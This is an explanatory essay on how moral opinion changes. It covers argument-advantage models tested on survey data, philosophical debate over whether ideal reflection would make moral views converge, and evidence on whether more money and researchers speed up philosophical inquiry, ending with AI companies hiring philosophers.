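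To measure this advantage, researchers ask people which general arguments could support each side of an issue, including the side they reject. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) used four generally accepted kinds of argument: harm, violence, fairness and liberty. If a participant thinks two of these support "yes" and one supports "no", the advantage of "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4, or 0.25. Scores from liberals and conservatives correlated at 0.92, so people seem able to report which arguments fit an opinion whether or not they share it.

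### How well the model predicts

As the model predicts, opinions with a larger advantage gained support faster over 44 years of American polling, among both conservatives and liberals. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* later reported a correlation of 0.79, across 35 policies, between a policy's advantage and the trend in its support. But the researchers measured the advantages after most of the change had happened, and people may find a winning argument easier to recognize after hearing it for decades.

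*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) used a model to make predictions for 102 opinions before the General Social Survey, a large American survey, released its next results. The 2021 results covered 60 of these opinions. The model got the direction of change right for 68 percent of them, compared with 60 percent for forecasts that extended past trends and 50 percent for guessing. It was much worse at predicting the size of the changes, and explained only 13 percent of the variation. Its typical error was 5.4 percentage points, hardly better than the 5.7 points from assuming that nothing would change.

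The conditions made prediction unusually difficult. During the pandemic, the survey moved from interviews to the web, and its response rate fell from 60 to 17 percent. Mass protests had also followed the murder of George Floyd, and a mob had attacked the US Capitol. When the researchers left out 14 questions related to these events, the model predicted the direction of change correctly 76 percent of the time and explained 39 percent of the variation. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence.

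In the test on 94 societies, the correlation between argument advantage and change in opinion was 0.63 across all 33 issues. Opinion also moved faster toward the side with the argument advantage in societies where people rely more on harm and fairness. Neither result establishes that arguments caused the change, since wealth or education might lead people to the same opinions.

Jansson and Strimling (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, an experiment in which they gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness could move both liberals and conservatives, while other arguments mostly persuaded conservatives. Jansson and Strimling add that American opinion has changed too quickly for the replacement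 of older generations to explain it, so many individuals must have changed their minds. Professional philosophers' answers to philosophical questions, by contrast, changed little between two surveys eleven years apart.

### Speeds and reversals

The table shows how fast opinion has moved on some of the 33 issues. The last column gives the percentage of people with a definite view who would hold the opinion after ten years of change at the estimated rate, starting from 50%.

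| Opinion | Argument advantage | Societies with data | Share after ten years, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 92 | 65 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | 45 | 63 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 93 | 59 |
| Keeping money one has found can be justified | 0.00 | 16 | 58 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | 93 | 56 |
| Parents beating their children can be justified | −0.28 | 35 | 53 |
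| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | 25 | 44 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | 37 | 44 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | 42 | 41 |

At these rates, acceptance of homosexuality would take about 43 years to rise from 20 to 80 percent, and acceptance of abortion about 115 years. The contrast is even sharper in the United States, where views have changed dramatically on gay rights and hardly at all on abortion rights, according to Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues.

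Support for immigrants' rights fell even though arguments about harm and fairness favor them. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were reacting to the growing number of migrants, which their model leaves out. Acceptance of parents beating their children rose despite the obvious argument from harm, though the change was small and only 35 societies had data on it.

Everyday manners show a mixed pattern too. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked people how appropriate it is to do things like sing, flirt or curse in settings such as a library or a bus. In 26 societies, they could compare the answers with data from twenty years earlier. Norms had become more permissive overall, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behavior. The researchers had expected norms to become stricter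 about inconsiderate behavior, but more relaxed about vulgarity. Participants were mostly young, with an average age of 27, so other people's norms may have changed differently.

A steady trend in opinion is not by itself moral progress. In the model, an opinion spreads because its supporters have arguments that more people accept, and it would spread just as fast if those arguments were bad. Someone who thinks morality is mainly about harm, fairness and liberty can see much of the trend as improvement, but they need a reason other than the trend itself. People who think purity and authority matter just as much will see a bias in public debate. Few people on either side would count the growing acceptance of keeping found money as progress. The trend is also limited to the issues on the list, which includes nothing about animals, so it can't show whether people have become more or less concerned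 about factory farming.

The same difficulty affects attempts to speed up moral change. In the model, doubling how often people hear arguments doubles the speed at which opinion moves. American surveys offer some support for this. Eriksson and colleagues found that liberals who often discussed politics were more likely to hold liberal moral opinions, while discussion made little difference among conservatives. However, this may be because people with strong opinions talk about politics more. Even if discussion speeds up change, it will push opinion towards whatever most people find persuasive, whether or not it is right.

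### The belief that people are getting worse

Opinions about divorce or drugs reveal little about how people treat one another, which most of the public thinks has become worse. For *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions put to about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about how other people's morality was changing. On 84 percent of the questions, a majority said that it had declined, and the proportion who said so stayed about the same over the seventy years. Surveys in 59 other countries gave a similar result. But 59 percent of Americans said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50 percent said the same of gay people.

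If morality had long been declining, people's descriptions of their own time should have become more negative. Mastroianni and Gilbert tested this with 107 survey questions about current behavior, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before or had let a stranger go ahead of them in line. About 4.5 million Americans answered these questions between 1965 and 2020, and each question was asked at least twice, at least ten years apart. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation in answers.

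A modest change can still produce such a small figure. If the share answering "yes" fell from 52.5 to 47.5 percent between two surveys of equal size, the year would explain only about 0.25 percent of the variation between individual answers. People may also misjudge or misremember behavior, though their answers depend less on shifting standards when the questions are about specific acts. Cooperation in a standard laboratory game, one of the few objective measures, rose between 1956 and 2017. Together these results make a steep, continuous decline very unlikely. But the stable answers are also no evidence that everyday kindness improved, even in decades when opinion on some moral issues changed greatly.

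Mastroianni and Gilbert think that two biases could produce the illusion of moral decline. People notice bad behavior more than good, and the news reports plenty of it, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade or lose their emotional force faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. If this explanation is right, people should perceive less decline over periods they cannot remember. In one experiment, participants rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.14 for twenty years before the participant's birth, 5.13 for the year of birth, 4.96 for the year they turned 20, and 4.27 for 2021, the year of the experiment. On average, they placed the start of the decline at about the time they were born. *Are people less moral than they used to be?* (Handley-Miner and Travis M., 2024) found the same pattern in a repeat of the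 experiment with 533 people.

The explanation also predicts that people should see less moral decline among those they know, because they have more positive information about them. In another experiment, participants said that people they had known since 2005 had become better by 2020, although they thought that people in general had become worse. Both results fit the explanation but don't confirm it, since people have other reasons to think well of their friends.

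## Whether moral views would converge under ideal reflection

Opinion surveys record what people think, usually after little reflection. If people disagree about ethics mainly because of haste, ignorance and bias, more time and better thinking could lead them to agree. Philosophers examine this possibility by imagining ideal reflection, in which people revise their values with full information, unlimited time and no errors of reasoning. Nobody can run this experiment, so the evidence consists of arguments about what would be left for such people to disagree about.

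### Reasons to expect agreement

Many moral disputes depend on facts. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organization Forethought, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disputes come from mistakes that people would admit as soon as someone pointed them out. Ideal reflection would end both kinds of dispute, and it might also remove biases, such as the effect of the order in which philosophers consider two trolley cases.

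Derek Parfit gave a historical reason for hope at the end of *Reasons and Persons*. He thought that religious belief had long held back moral reasoning, and that very few people had ever made non-religious ethics their life's work. He concluded that the subject was too young for anyone to predict whether it would reach agreement as mathematics has. This is a reason not to rule out convergence, but hardly evidence for it. In population ethics, which grew out of the same book, researchers still disagree about which plausible principles to give up.

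### Parfit's Triple Theory

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that three rival traditions already agree more than their members think. Rule consequentialists tell people to follow the rules whose general acceptance would make things go best. Kantians, in Parfit's version, tell people to follow the principles that everyone could rationally want everyone to accept. Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. McNaughton and Rawling report in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles* that the book was originally titled *Climbing the Mountain* because Parfit saw the three groups as climbing the same mountain by different routes.

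Parfit called the result the Triple Theory. According to Chappell's *Parfit's Ethics* (2021), the theory holds that an act is wrong exactly when it breaks a principle that passes all three tests. The claim concerns only the best versions of the theories, and only which acts are wrong, so their supporters may still disagree about why those acts are wrong. A critic can refute the claim by finding a principle that passes one test and fails another.

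Suppose the only way to save someone's life is to destroy another person's leg without their consent. Many people favor a principle that forbids this. Parfit argues that contractualists cannot defend that principle by saying the act is wrong, since their test is supposed to establish what is wrong. He thinks they can only compare the burdens, and since losing a life is worse than losing a leg, they should agree with the rule consequentialists. Michael Otsuka answers that using someone's body as a means may itself be a reason against the act, and that our sense of wrongness helps us notice that reason.

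The Kantian test raises a different difficulty, because the best principles might require you to let your own child die so that others can live, and it is not obvious that you could rationally want everyone to accept them. Parfit answers that we often have enough reason to choose either what is best for us and our families or what is best overall. He adds that a principle accepted at all times would affect millions of lives. Chappell finds it odd that the number of unrelated generations that come later should affect whether you may sacrifice your child.

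Parfit also had to change the theories to make them agree. Scanlon did not let people reject a principle because of how many people it would burden. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) considers a principle that would have doctors give one person twenty more years of life rather than give a thousand people five more years each. He argues that the thousand could reasonably reject it because together they would lose 5,000 years. That is plausible, but anyone who became a contractualist to stop large numbers from outweighing individuals will think it gives up what drew them to the theory.

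According to the Times Higher Education article *On What Matters, Volumes I and II*, Parfit allowed that the three parts of his theory might sometimes conflict, but thought this would show only that they needed more revision. If philosophers may revise the parts whenever they conflict, it is hard to say what would count against the claim that they converge.

Even if the Triple Theory succeeded completely, it would leave many moral questions open. Chappell points out that it leaves out act consequentialists, who judge each act directly by its results, and virtue ethicists, who were the largest group in the 2020 survey of philosophers. The theory also relies on the idea of things going best without saying what is best, so two people could accept it and still disagree about whether a larger population of happy people is better than a smaller one.

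### Coherent people with terrible values

The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that reflection would lead everyone to the same values, however long it went on. She holds that a normative claim is true if it is "entailed from within the practical point of view" (quoted in Schwartz and Velasco 2019). Roughly, what you have reason to do follows from your own values and the facts. She considers an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer, knows every relevant fact and never contradicts himself. She thinks he has made no mistake, though everyone else has good reason to stop him.

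Parfit tried to show that some desires are irrational whatever else a person wants. He imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. Street replied in 2009 that such a man seems less irrational once we imagine him in detail. Perhaps every Tuesday he becomes detached from pain, like a monk walking on hot coals, so that it doesn't really make him suffer.

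Chappell answers her in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Suppose the man must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will ensure that he fully experiences the suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, only to pain that didn't bother him. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit thought.

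Chappell's reply makes the man's choice look crazy, but it doesn't show that he has contradicted himself or overlooked a fact. Parfit would say the man has overlooked a reason, because everyone has a reason to avoid future agony. If ideal reflection rules out overlooking reasons, people who reflect ideally will agree almost by definition, but we can't identify them without already knowing the moral truth. If it rules out only inconsistency and factual mistakes, Caligula can reflect ideally and remain a sadist.

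Street's characters are imaginary. Real people have similar bodies, emotions and evolutionary histories, so they might agree with one another after reflection even if they would never agree with Caligula.

### Choosing how to reflect

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the popular view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value. He argues that a person can be idealized in many ways, and that no fact seems to determine which is right. For example, a novel might contain no falsehoods or bad arguments but regularly turn altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may call this effect brainwashing, but after reading it she would call it insight. What her idealized self values could therefore depend on whether that self has read the novel.

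She might use her present preferences to choose how to reflect. But people are often torn about this too, and their preferences about reflection may be as mistaken as any others. Asking which method her ideal self would choose is circular, since someone who has been through a bad process may well approve of it. A neutral method would avoid both problems, but it would still need a rule for how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition, and Carlsmith thinks choosing that rule is already a value judgment.

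Full information may not produce a single answer either. Someone who reads every book must still read them in some order, and the order may affect which views they end up with. Carlsmith concludes that people partly have to choose their values, since they cannot simply discover what an ideal self would want. He still sees limits on that choice, because hardly any plausible version of himself would want to torture cats. Moral realists can instead say that the best method of reflection is the one most likely to find the truth, but they then need some way of telling which one that is.

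### An example: hens and happy lives

Suppose Maya and Tom reflect perfectly on whether their country should farm hens. Tom at first supports factory farms because he thinks hens feel nothing. He then learns that they suffer, changes his mind, and agrees with Maya that the farms should close. According to Forethought, people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, so agreement on this point alone would matter a great deal.

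Then someone proposes new farms, where a billion hens would have pleasant lives and painless deaths. Suppose each hen's life adds 1 unit of well-being, and the extra land and labor would reduce people's well-being by 200 million units. Maya starts from the intuition that an extra good life makes the world better, so she counts a net gain of 800 million. Tom starts from the intuition that a choice can be worse only if it gives someone a complaint. If the farms are built, people have a complaint about their loss. If they aren't, the hens never exist and so have no complaint about missing a pleasant life, so Tom opposes the farms.

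Maya asks Tom why he thinks creating a miserable hen is bad but creating a happy one isn't good. He says the miserable hen would have a complaint. She then describes a couple who can have a child now, whose life will be worth 50, or wait and have a different child, whose life will be worth 80. If they don't wait, the first child will be glad to be alive and the second will never exist to complain, so Tom has to say that waiting is no better. He finds this hard to believe but accepts it. Maya has to accept Parfit's repugnant conclusion about vast populations with lives barely worth living.

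By now they agree about every fact, and both are consistent. They disagree only about whether a good life that nobody would otherwise have lived counts as a gain. Each can point to an unwelcome implication of the other's view, but they also weigh those implications differently. A realist will say that one of them is missing a truth, and that an argument neither has thought of might reveal it. So the example proves that good information and consistency don't guarantee agreement, but it leaves open whether the two will eventually agree.

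### How much agreement a very good future needs

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether reflection would produce enough agreement for humanity to achieve most of what it could. Forethought's *Better Futures* defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90 percent of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least half. A future has half the value of the best one if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best one and extinction.

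They argue that even a rich, free and peaceful world might achieve less than half of the value that was possible. On many views, the value of the future is more like a product of several factors than a sum, so one serious flaw can ruin it. A civilization might be wonderful for its citizens but mistreat animals, or create far too few happy people. For example, if a civilization scored 0.8 on each of five factors, it would achieve only 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of the possible value.

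Because the target is so small, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. If moral realism is true, as most philosophers think, the correct view may be strange and demanding. People could accept it but ignore it, as many do with the duty to give to charity, or they could avoid learning about it. Extra wealth may not make them much more generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their fortunes without shrinking them, but give away about $50 billion.

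If anti-realism is true, people have no independent truth to converge on, and ethics leaves many details on which they could disagree. Even two people who concluded that only pleasant experience matters would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences was best. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people with different starting points should reach the same answer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think present agreement is a poor guide to whether moral views would converge. They compare moral reflection to walking. People who set out from the same place in different directions will still be close together after ten meters, but perhaps not after a hundred miles. For example, people who value pleasure and people who value the satisfaction of desires both want to cure diseases today, but with enough technology they would create very different lives.

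That comparison assumes that nothing guides the walkers. If some arguments are better than others, people who begin far apart may end up closer together. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog is somewhat more hopeful that enough competence would reveal moral truths. Michael Huemer's argument from the spread of liberal values would also support convergence, though other explanations fit the history at least as well.

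One can also reject the target. MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition implies that a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction is better than a guaranteed happy and free world, if that world achieves less than half of what is possible. They admit this is not intuitively obvious. Someone who finds it absurd can reasonably conclude that much less agreement would be enough.

### Bargaining without agreement

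People who will never agree can still make deals for moral reasons, which Toby Ord calls moral trade. If one person cares most about recycling and another about litter, the first can agree to stop littering if the second starts recycling, and both will think the world has improved. Maya and Tom could also make a deal that gives Maya a billion happy hens without her persuading Tom that they matter. If Maya and her allies pay the people who would bear the cost of the new farms, nobody has a complaint, so Tom has no reason to object.

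MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade of this kind is more likely than general agreement to lead to a mostly-great future. If most people wanted a pleasant society in our galaxy while a minority wanted as much happiness as possible anywhere, the minority could have the other galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Mainly because of such arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1 percent of its potential to between 5 and 10 percent.

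Trade works much less well when both sides want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two groups that each want every galaxy for their favorite experience have little to exchange, even if their theories are very similar. Bargaining also invites threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care hand over resources, and carrying out even a few such threats could destroy a great deal of value.

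Another problem is that the results of bargaining depend on who has power and what happens if talks fail. Animals and future people cannot bargain, so they benefit only if someone with resources cares about them, and a small ruling group might include nobody who does. The parties must also accept some bargaining rules, and they may disagree about fairness as deeply as about anything else.

### What to do in each case

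If moral views would converge on the truth, more reflection is worthwhile, and it makes sense to postpone irreversible decisions until people have done it. If they would not, faster inquiry could make conflict worse. For example, hedonists and their rivals who now work together to cure diseases would find out sooner that they want incompatible futures. Compromise would then matter more than discovery, though some reflection would still help each side correct its factual mistakes and work out what it was willing to trade.

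MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend giving more weight to the possibility that moral views broadly converge, because they think we can achieve more in that case. They imagine someone with a billionth of all power who increases it a hundredfold. If nobody's values converge, this gains about a millionth of the value the future would have if that person controlled everything. If values do converge, and a surviving civilization would achieve a tenth of its potential, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would gain as much. They think a dedicated person could do better than that.

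This bet is most attractive to people who are unsure of their values. Someone already certain that cruelty to animals is a grave wrong has something to lose by deferring to a long process that might lead them to abandon that belief.

Compromise may also be easier to reach early. People of ordinary means want many things that are cheap to provide, so a deal made now could satisfy most of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that once people are very rich, whatever they still want may take unlimited resources, which would make a deal much harder to reach.

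## Evidence on whether more money and researchers speed up inquiry

If reflection would bring people closer to the moral truth, there is a case for speeding it up, and the obvious way to try is to pay more people to do philosophy. Universities have greatly expanded philosophy since the Second World War, though for other reasons, so we can ask what that achieved.

### The growth of the profession

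The best figures are for the United States. Membership of the American Philosophical Association (APA), the main professional body there, rose from roughly 1,200 in 1950 to more than 8,000 in 1990. In fall 2023, about 744 departments awarded philosophy degrees and employed 8,620 full- and part-time faculty, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Philosophy Departments*. *Recent Trends in Philosophy Degrees (1987–2014)* (Blog of the APA, 2016) reports that American universities never awarded more than 400 philosophy doctorates in a year before 2003. They awarded 454 in 2014, down more than 12 percent from 2013.

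Universities pay for most philosophical research through professors' salaries, so it seldom appears in budgets as research. About 5,400 American philosophy professors have tenure or are on track for it. If each costs $120,000 a year and spends a third of their time on research, a rough estimate of the cost of their research is a little over $200 million a year.

Output has grown as well. Philosophers now publish in the "growing thousands", according to Ross's abstract on the LSE website, and most of these publications seem to add to disagreement. Surveys can't show whether agreement rose as the profession grew, because the first large one was in 2009. Philosophers moved no closer to consensus between then and 2020, but this was not a period of rapid growth. The number of American students graduating in philosophy fell from about 9,000 to 8,200 a year.

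The main evidence for the decades before 2009 is that philosophers still disagree about nearly all the problems Russell listed in 1912. This makes it unlikely that the profession's several-fold growth had a dramatic effect on the big questions. It is weaker evidence against a modest effect, because nobody knows what a smaller profession would have achieved, and many of the new philosophers worked on questions that nobody was asking in 1950.

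### A model of how researchers produce ideas

Economists who study growth often describe research with a simple equation. In the version used by Jones, an economist at Stanford:

new ideas per year = δ × *S*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>φ</sup>

Here *S* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, *A* is the existing stock of ideas, and δ is a scaling constant. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas. Jones expects λ to be lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries mostly help later research, as Frege's logic helped Gödel. It is negative if people find the easiest ideas first and leave the harder ones, which Jones compares to fishing in a pond with a limited stock.

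Suppose λ is 0.5 and a donor pays for ten times as many researchers. New ideas then arrive 10<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 3.2, times as fast, so results that would have taken the original group a century take about 32 years. This holds for any value of φ, because both groups pass through the same stock of ideas. But the larger group uses 3.2 times as much labor in total to reach the same results, so the faster route costs the donor more. The table shows how much these figures depend on λ.

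| λ | Rate with twice the researchers | Rate with ten times the researchers | Years for ten times the researchers to do a century's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 56 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 32 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 5.6 times | 18 |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 10 |

Published estimates suggest that duplication is a serious problem. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review of many studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. These studies are about technology and economic productivity, and the results are uncertain even there. In computer chess, for example, the strength of programs is easy to measure, but it is unclear whether to count the effort of only the few people who build the best programs or of everyone who works on game-playing software. The paper reports that researchers often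 can't find any measure of effort that predicts output better than assuming effort makes no difference.

Progress in philosophy is even harder to measure because its output has no agreed unit. Counting papers would treat a theory and its refutation as two ideas, without showing whether anyone was closer to an answer. The equation also assumes a single stock of ideas that every researcher can use, but philosophers start from incompatible assumptions and are reluctant to rely on one another's conclusions. They may therefore get less help from past work than scientists do, which would lower φ. Applying the model to philosophy is conjecture, and any value of λ would be a guess, but the model helps to state what a funder would need to know.

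### Evidence from the sciences

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, defined research productivity as the growth rate of an industry or an economy divided by the number of researchers. Engineers doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years for nearly half a century, but by the end of that period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for the treatment of cancer and heart disease. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold.

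The size of these declines depends on how productivity is defined. Suppose a team adds 10 units of output every year. That is 10 percent growth when output is 100, but only 5 percent when output is 200. The team's measured productivity has halved, even though it adds as much each year as before. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark, and Bloom and his coauthors say that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

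These figures don't carry over to philosophy, which has no growth rate to put into the calculation, but one possible cause of the decline might apply there too. Research cited by Bloom and his coauthors shows that inventors now get their first patent at an older age and work in larger teams, apparently because they have more to learn before they can contribute. A philosopher who wants to define knowledge must likewise study about sixty years of failed definitions, usually without a team to share the reading. Philosophers can avoid some of this burden by opening a new topic, as Clark and Chalmers did when they argued that a notebook can be part of someone's mind.

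More researchers might even hinder one another. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that in years when a field published more papers, its most-cited works changed less. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 papers and the next year's was 0.25 in fields that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields that published 100,000. They also counted a paper as disruptive if later papers mostly cited it without citing its sources. The share of disruptive papers was 49 percent in the smaller fields and 13 percent in the larger ones.

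Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on works they already know, and that so many new ideas compete for attention that none gets enough. They could not rule out other causes, though the pattern remained after they allowed for the passage of time. Their explanation doesn't depend on experiments, so it could also apply to philosophers, who have limited time to read too. The effect should be weaker in philosophy, though, because the field is far smaller than the largest sciences. A stable canon is also a less reliable sign of stagnation in philosophy, where people study old texts partly for their own sake. They may also keep citing a philosopher such as Gettier because they are still trying to answer him.

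Who does the research may matter as much as how many people do it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared 3,076 small areas of research that had lost one of 452 eminent life scientists, who died while still active, with about 31,000 similar areas whose leading figures had survived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the area, and other scientists published 8.6 percent more. Most of these other scientists came from outside the area. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

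Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a star was enough to discourage outsiders. The stars do not seem to have kept them away by controlling grants or journals. The total number of papers rose by only about 5 percent, which may be due to chance, so the deaths mainly changed the direction of research.

Azoulay and his coauthors warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. Philosophers seldom write together, so few have collaborators in this sense, and a high citation count is weaker evidence of a good idea when nobody can test the idea. Still, deference to eminent people is at least as likely in a subject without experiments, because no experimental result can show that they are wrong. Chalmers has pointed to Quine's influence on the profession, which may be an example. If such cases are common, a donor might achieve more by supporting newcomers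 with different assumptions than by enlarging the groups around famous philosophers.

### Large grants and prizes

The most direct evidence would come from philosophical topics that suddenly received a lot of money. The John Templeton Foundation, which an investor set up in 1987 to support research on science, religion and what he called the big questions, has funded several such topics. In 2010 it gave $4.4 million to a four-year project on free will led by Alfred Mele at Florida State University, and in 2012 it gave $5 million to a project on immortality led by John Martin Fischer at the University of California, Riverside. Both projects supported scientists and theologians as well as philosophers.

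Opinion on free will changed little between the PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020, which happen to fall before and after Mele's project. But a grant of this size would be unlikely to change opinion visibly even if money were fairly effective at speeding up research. If a fiftieth of American philosophers' research time goes to free will, that time is worth about $4 million a year, and the grant added $1.1 million a year, or about a quarter. With λ at 0.5, research would have gone about 12 percent faster for four years, so philosophers would have reached their results about six months earlier.

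Grants have a clearer effect where philosophers need data. In 2018 the Templeton foundation gave about $2.6 million to a project in which Machery, Stich and the anthropologist Clark Barrett compare how people in different cultures think about knowledge, understanding and wisdom. A philosopher working alone could not do this kind of research, because it needs staff and translators in many countries.

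A related foundation, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, has funded a new way of conducting disputes, in which supporters of rival scientific theories of consciousness agreed in advance on experiments for which their theories made different predictions. One theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. The other identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integrated causal structure, which its supporters expect to find mainly at the back of the brain. The first large results, from 256 people, appeared in *Nature* in 2025 and went against some predictions of each theory. The funding paid for a better test than either side had run alone, but supporters of both theories kept their views. The experiments also didn't address the philosophical question of why any brain process involves experience at all.

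In 2018 the investor Bill Miller, a former doctoral student in philosophy at Johns Hopkins University, gave its philosophy department $75 million, partly to expand the faculty from 13 to 22. The gift will very probably lead to more philosophy at Johns Hopkins, but it is much harder to tell whether it will do so overall, because a department that hires established professors takes them from other universities.

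Money also influences what people study. *Report on the State of Scholarship in the Humanities* (Boghossian, Appiah and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the Mellon Foundation, a major funder of the humanities, for deciding in 2020 to prioritize social justice in all its grants. Some philosophers have a similar concern about Templeton's interest in religion. Since most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, a donor who pays for more work in that field will probably get more published arguments for theism, whether or not God exists. Other donors have founded institutes for global priorities research, which direct philosophers towards practical questions.

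The largest prizes are unlikely to speed up research much because they reward whole careers. Charles Taylor was 84 when he won the first $1 million Berggruen Prize for philosophy in 2016, and Alvin Plantinga was 84 when he won the Templeton Prize the next year. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's contest for an argument that raises donations showed that a prize for a specific task can do more. But they could choose a winner by counting the money readers gave, and nobody can judge a solution to the problem of free will that way.

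### Talent, incentives or the questions themselves

If the shortage of good philosophers limits progress, the job market suggests that money could help. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences counted 410 new permanent faculty in philosophy for 2023–24, while doctoral programs admitted 570 students in fall 2023. Some of those students will drop out or choose other careers, but some who could do valuable research will not find a post. A larger profession is also more likely to include someone exceptional. Jones makes this point about population, arguing that more people means more Newtons. In philosophy, a few people such as Frege and Parfit greatly influenced later work.

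A skeptic can reply that universities already hire the best candidates, so the next thousand philosophers would achieve less than the present ones. Erdil and his coauthors mention the same problem in other fields, where an additional researcher may be less productive than the average one. The problem is less serious if hiring committees are poor at recognizing talent, and the slow reception of Frege's logic suggests that experts can miss even very good work.

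People who blame incentives for philosophy's slow progress expect little from hiring more philosophers under the current incentives. Departments reward publishing, so new philosophers would add to the papers that their colleagues already have no time to read. Chu and Evans recommend that leading institutions instead reward fewer, deeper and more original papers, which would cost much less than doubling the profession. But scientists face similar pressures, so incentives might slow philosophy down without explaining why it is slower than science.

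The remaining possibility is that the questions themselves are the obstacle. Population ethics gives this view some support. A few researchers with modest funding proved its main theorems. Ten times as many people might have proved them sooner, but it is hard to see how they could have made everyone agree on which condition to give up. On this view, λ could be fairly high for finding arguments and close to zero for ending disagreement. An optimist can answer that problems often look hopeless until someone finds a new method, and that more people would have more chances to find one.

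These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from the existing evidence how much each contributes. A donor could help find out by listing forty open questions of similar difficulty, choosing twenty at random for extra funding, and asking philosophers about all forty before and after. Judges who did not know which questions had received money could also assess whether the arguments had improved. This would take ten years or more, and the judges would disagree about what counts as improvement, but even a modest trial would provide better evidence than we have now.

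### Philosophy's resources in 2026

Much of academic philosophy is shrinking. American departments hired 410 faculty for 2023–24, after losing an average of 620 a year over the previous two years. About a quarter of department heads expected to have fewer tenure-track posts in the future, and 13 percent expected more. The number of students graduating in philosophy fell by 15 percent, from about 8,300 in 2021 to 7,100 in 2024.

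Some universities are closing their philosophy programs. *Wichita State to Eliminate Philosophy Major* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the university will end its program in July 2027. Kansas's board of regents had required the program to have 25 majors, and the department learned only in January 2026 that first- and second-year students did not count. Half of all American philosophy departments have 14 or fewer majors in their last two years of study, so most would not meet this requirement. If universities hire philosophers mainly to teach, a decline in students will reduce research even if the research is useful.

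Demand from AI companies has grown at the same time. Daily Nous' *The Demand for Philosophers* once reported no major growth in demand outside universities. In July 2026, *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026) reported that a growing number of AI companies were recruiting philosophers. *News* (Steinbauer, 2026) reports that unemployment among American philosophy graduates was 5.1 percent in 2024, compared with 7 percent for computer science graduates. The unemployment rate for philosophy graduates is weak evidence about research, since most of them do not become philosophers.

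AI companies can offer philosophers salaries, computing power and urgent practical problems that few university departments can match. But a company may keep useful results private, and its employees may find it hard to pursue conclusions that would harm its business. A philosopher who moves from a university to a company might make faster progress on how an AI system should behave but publish less for other philosophers to read and criticize.

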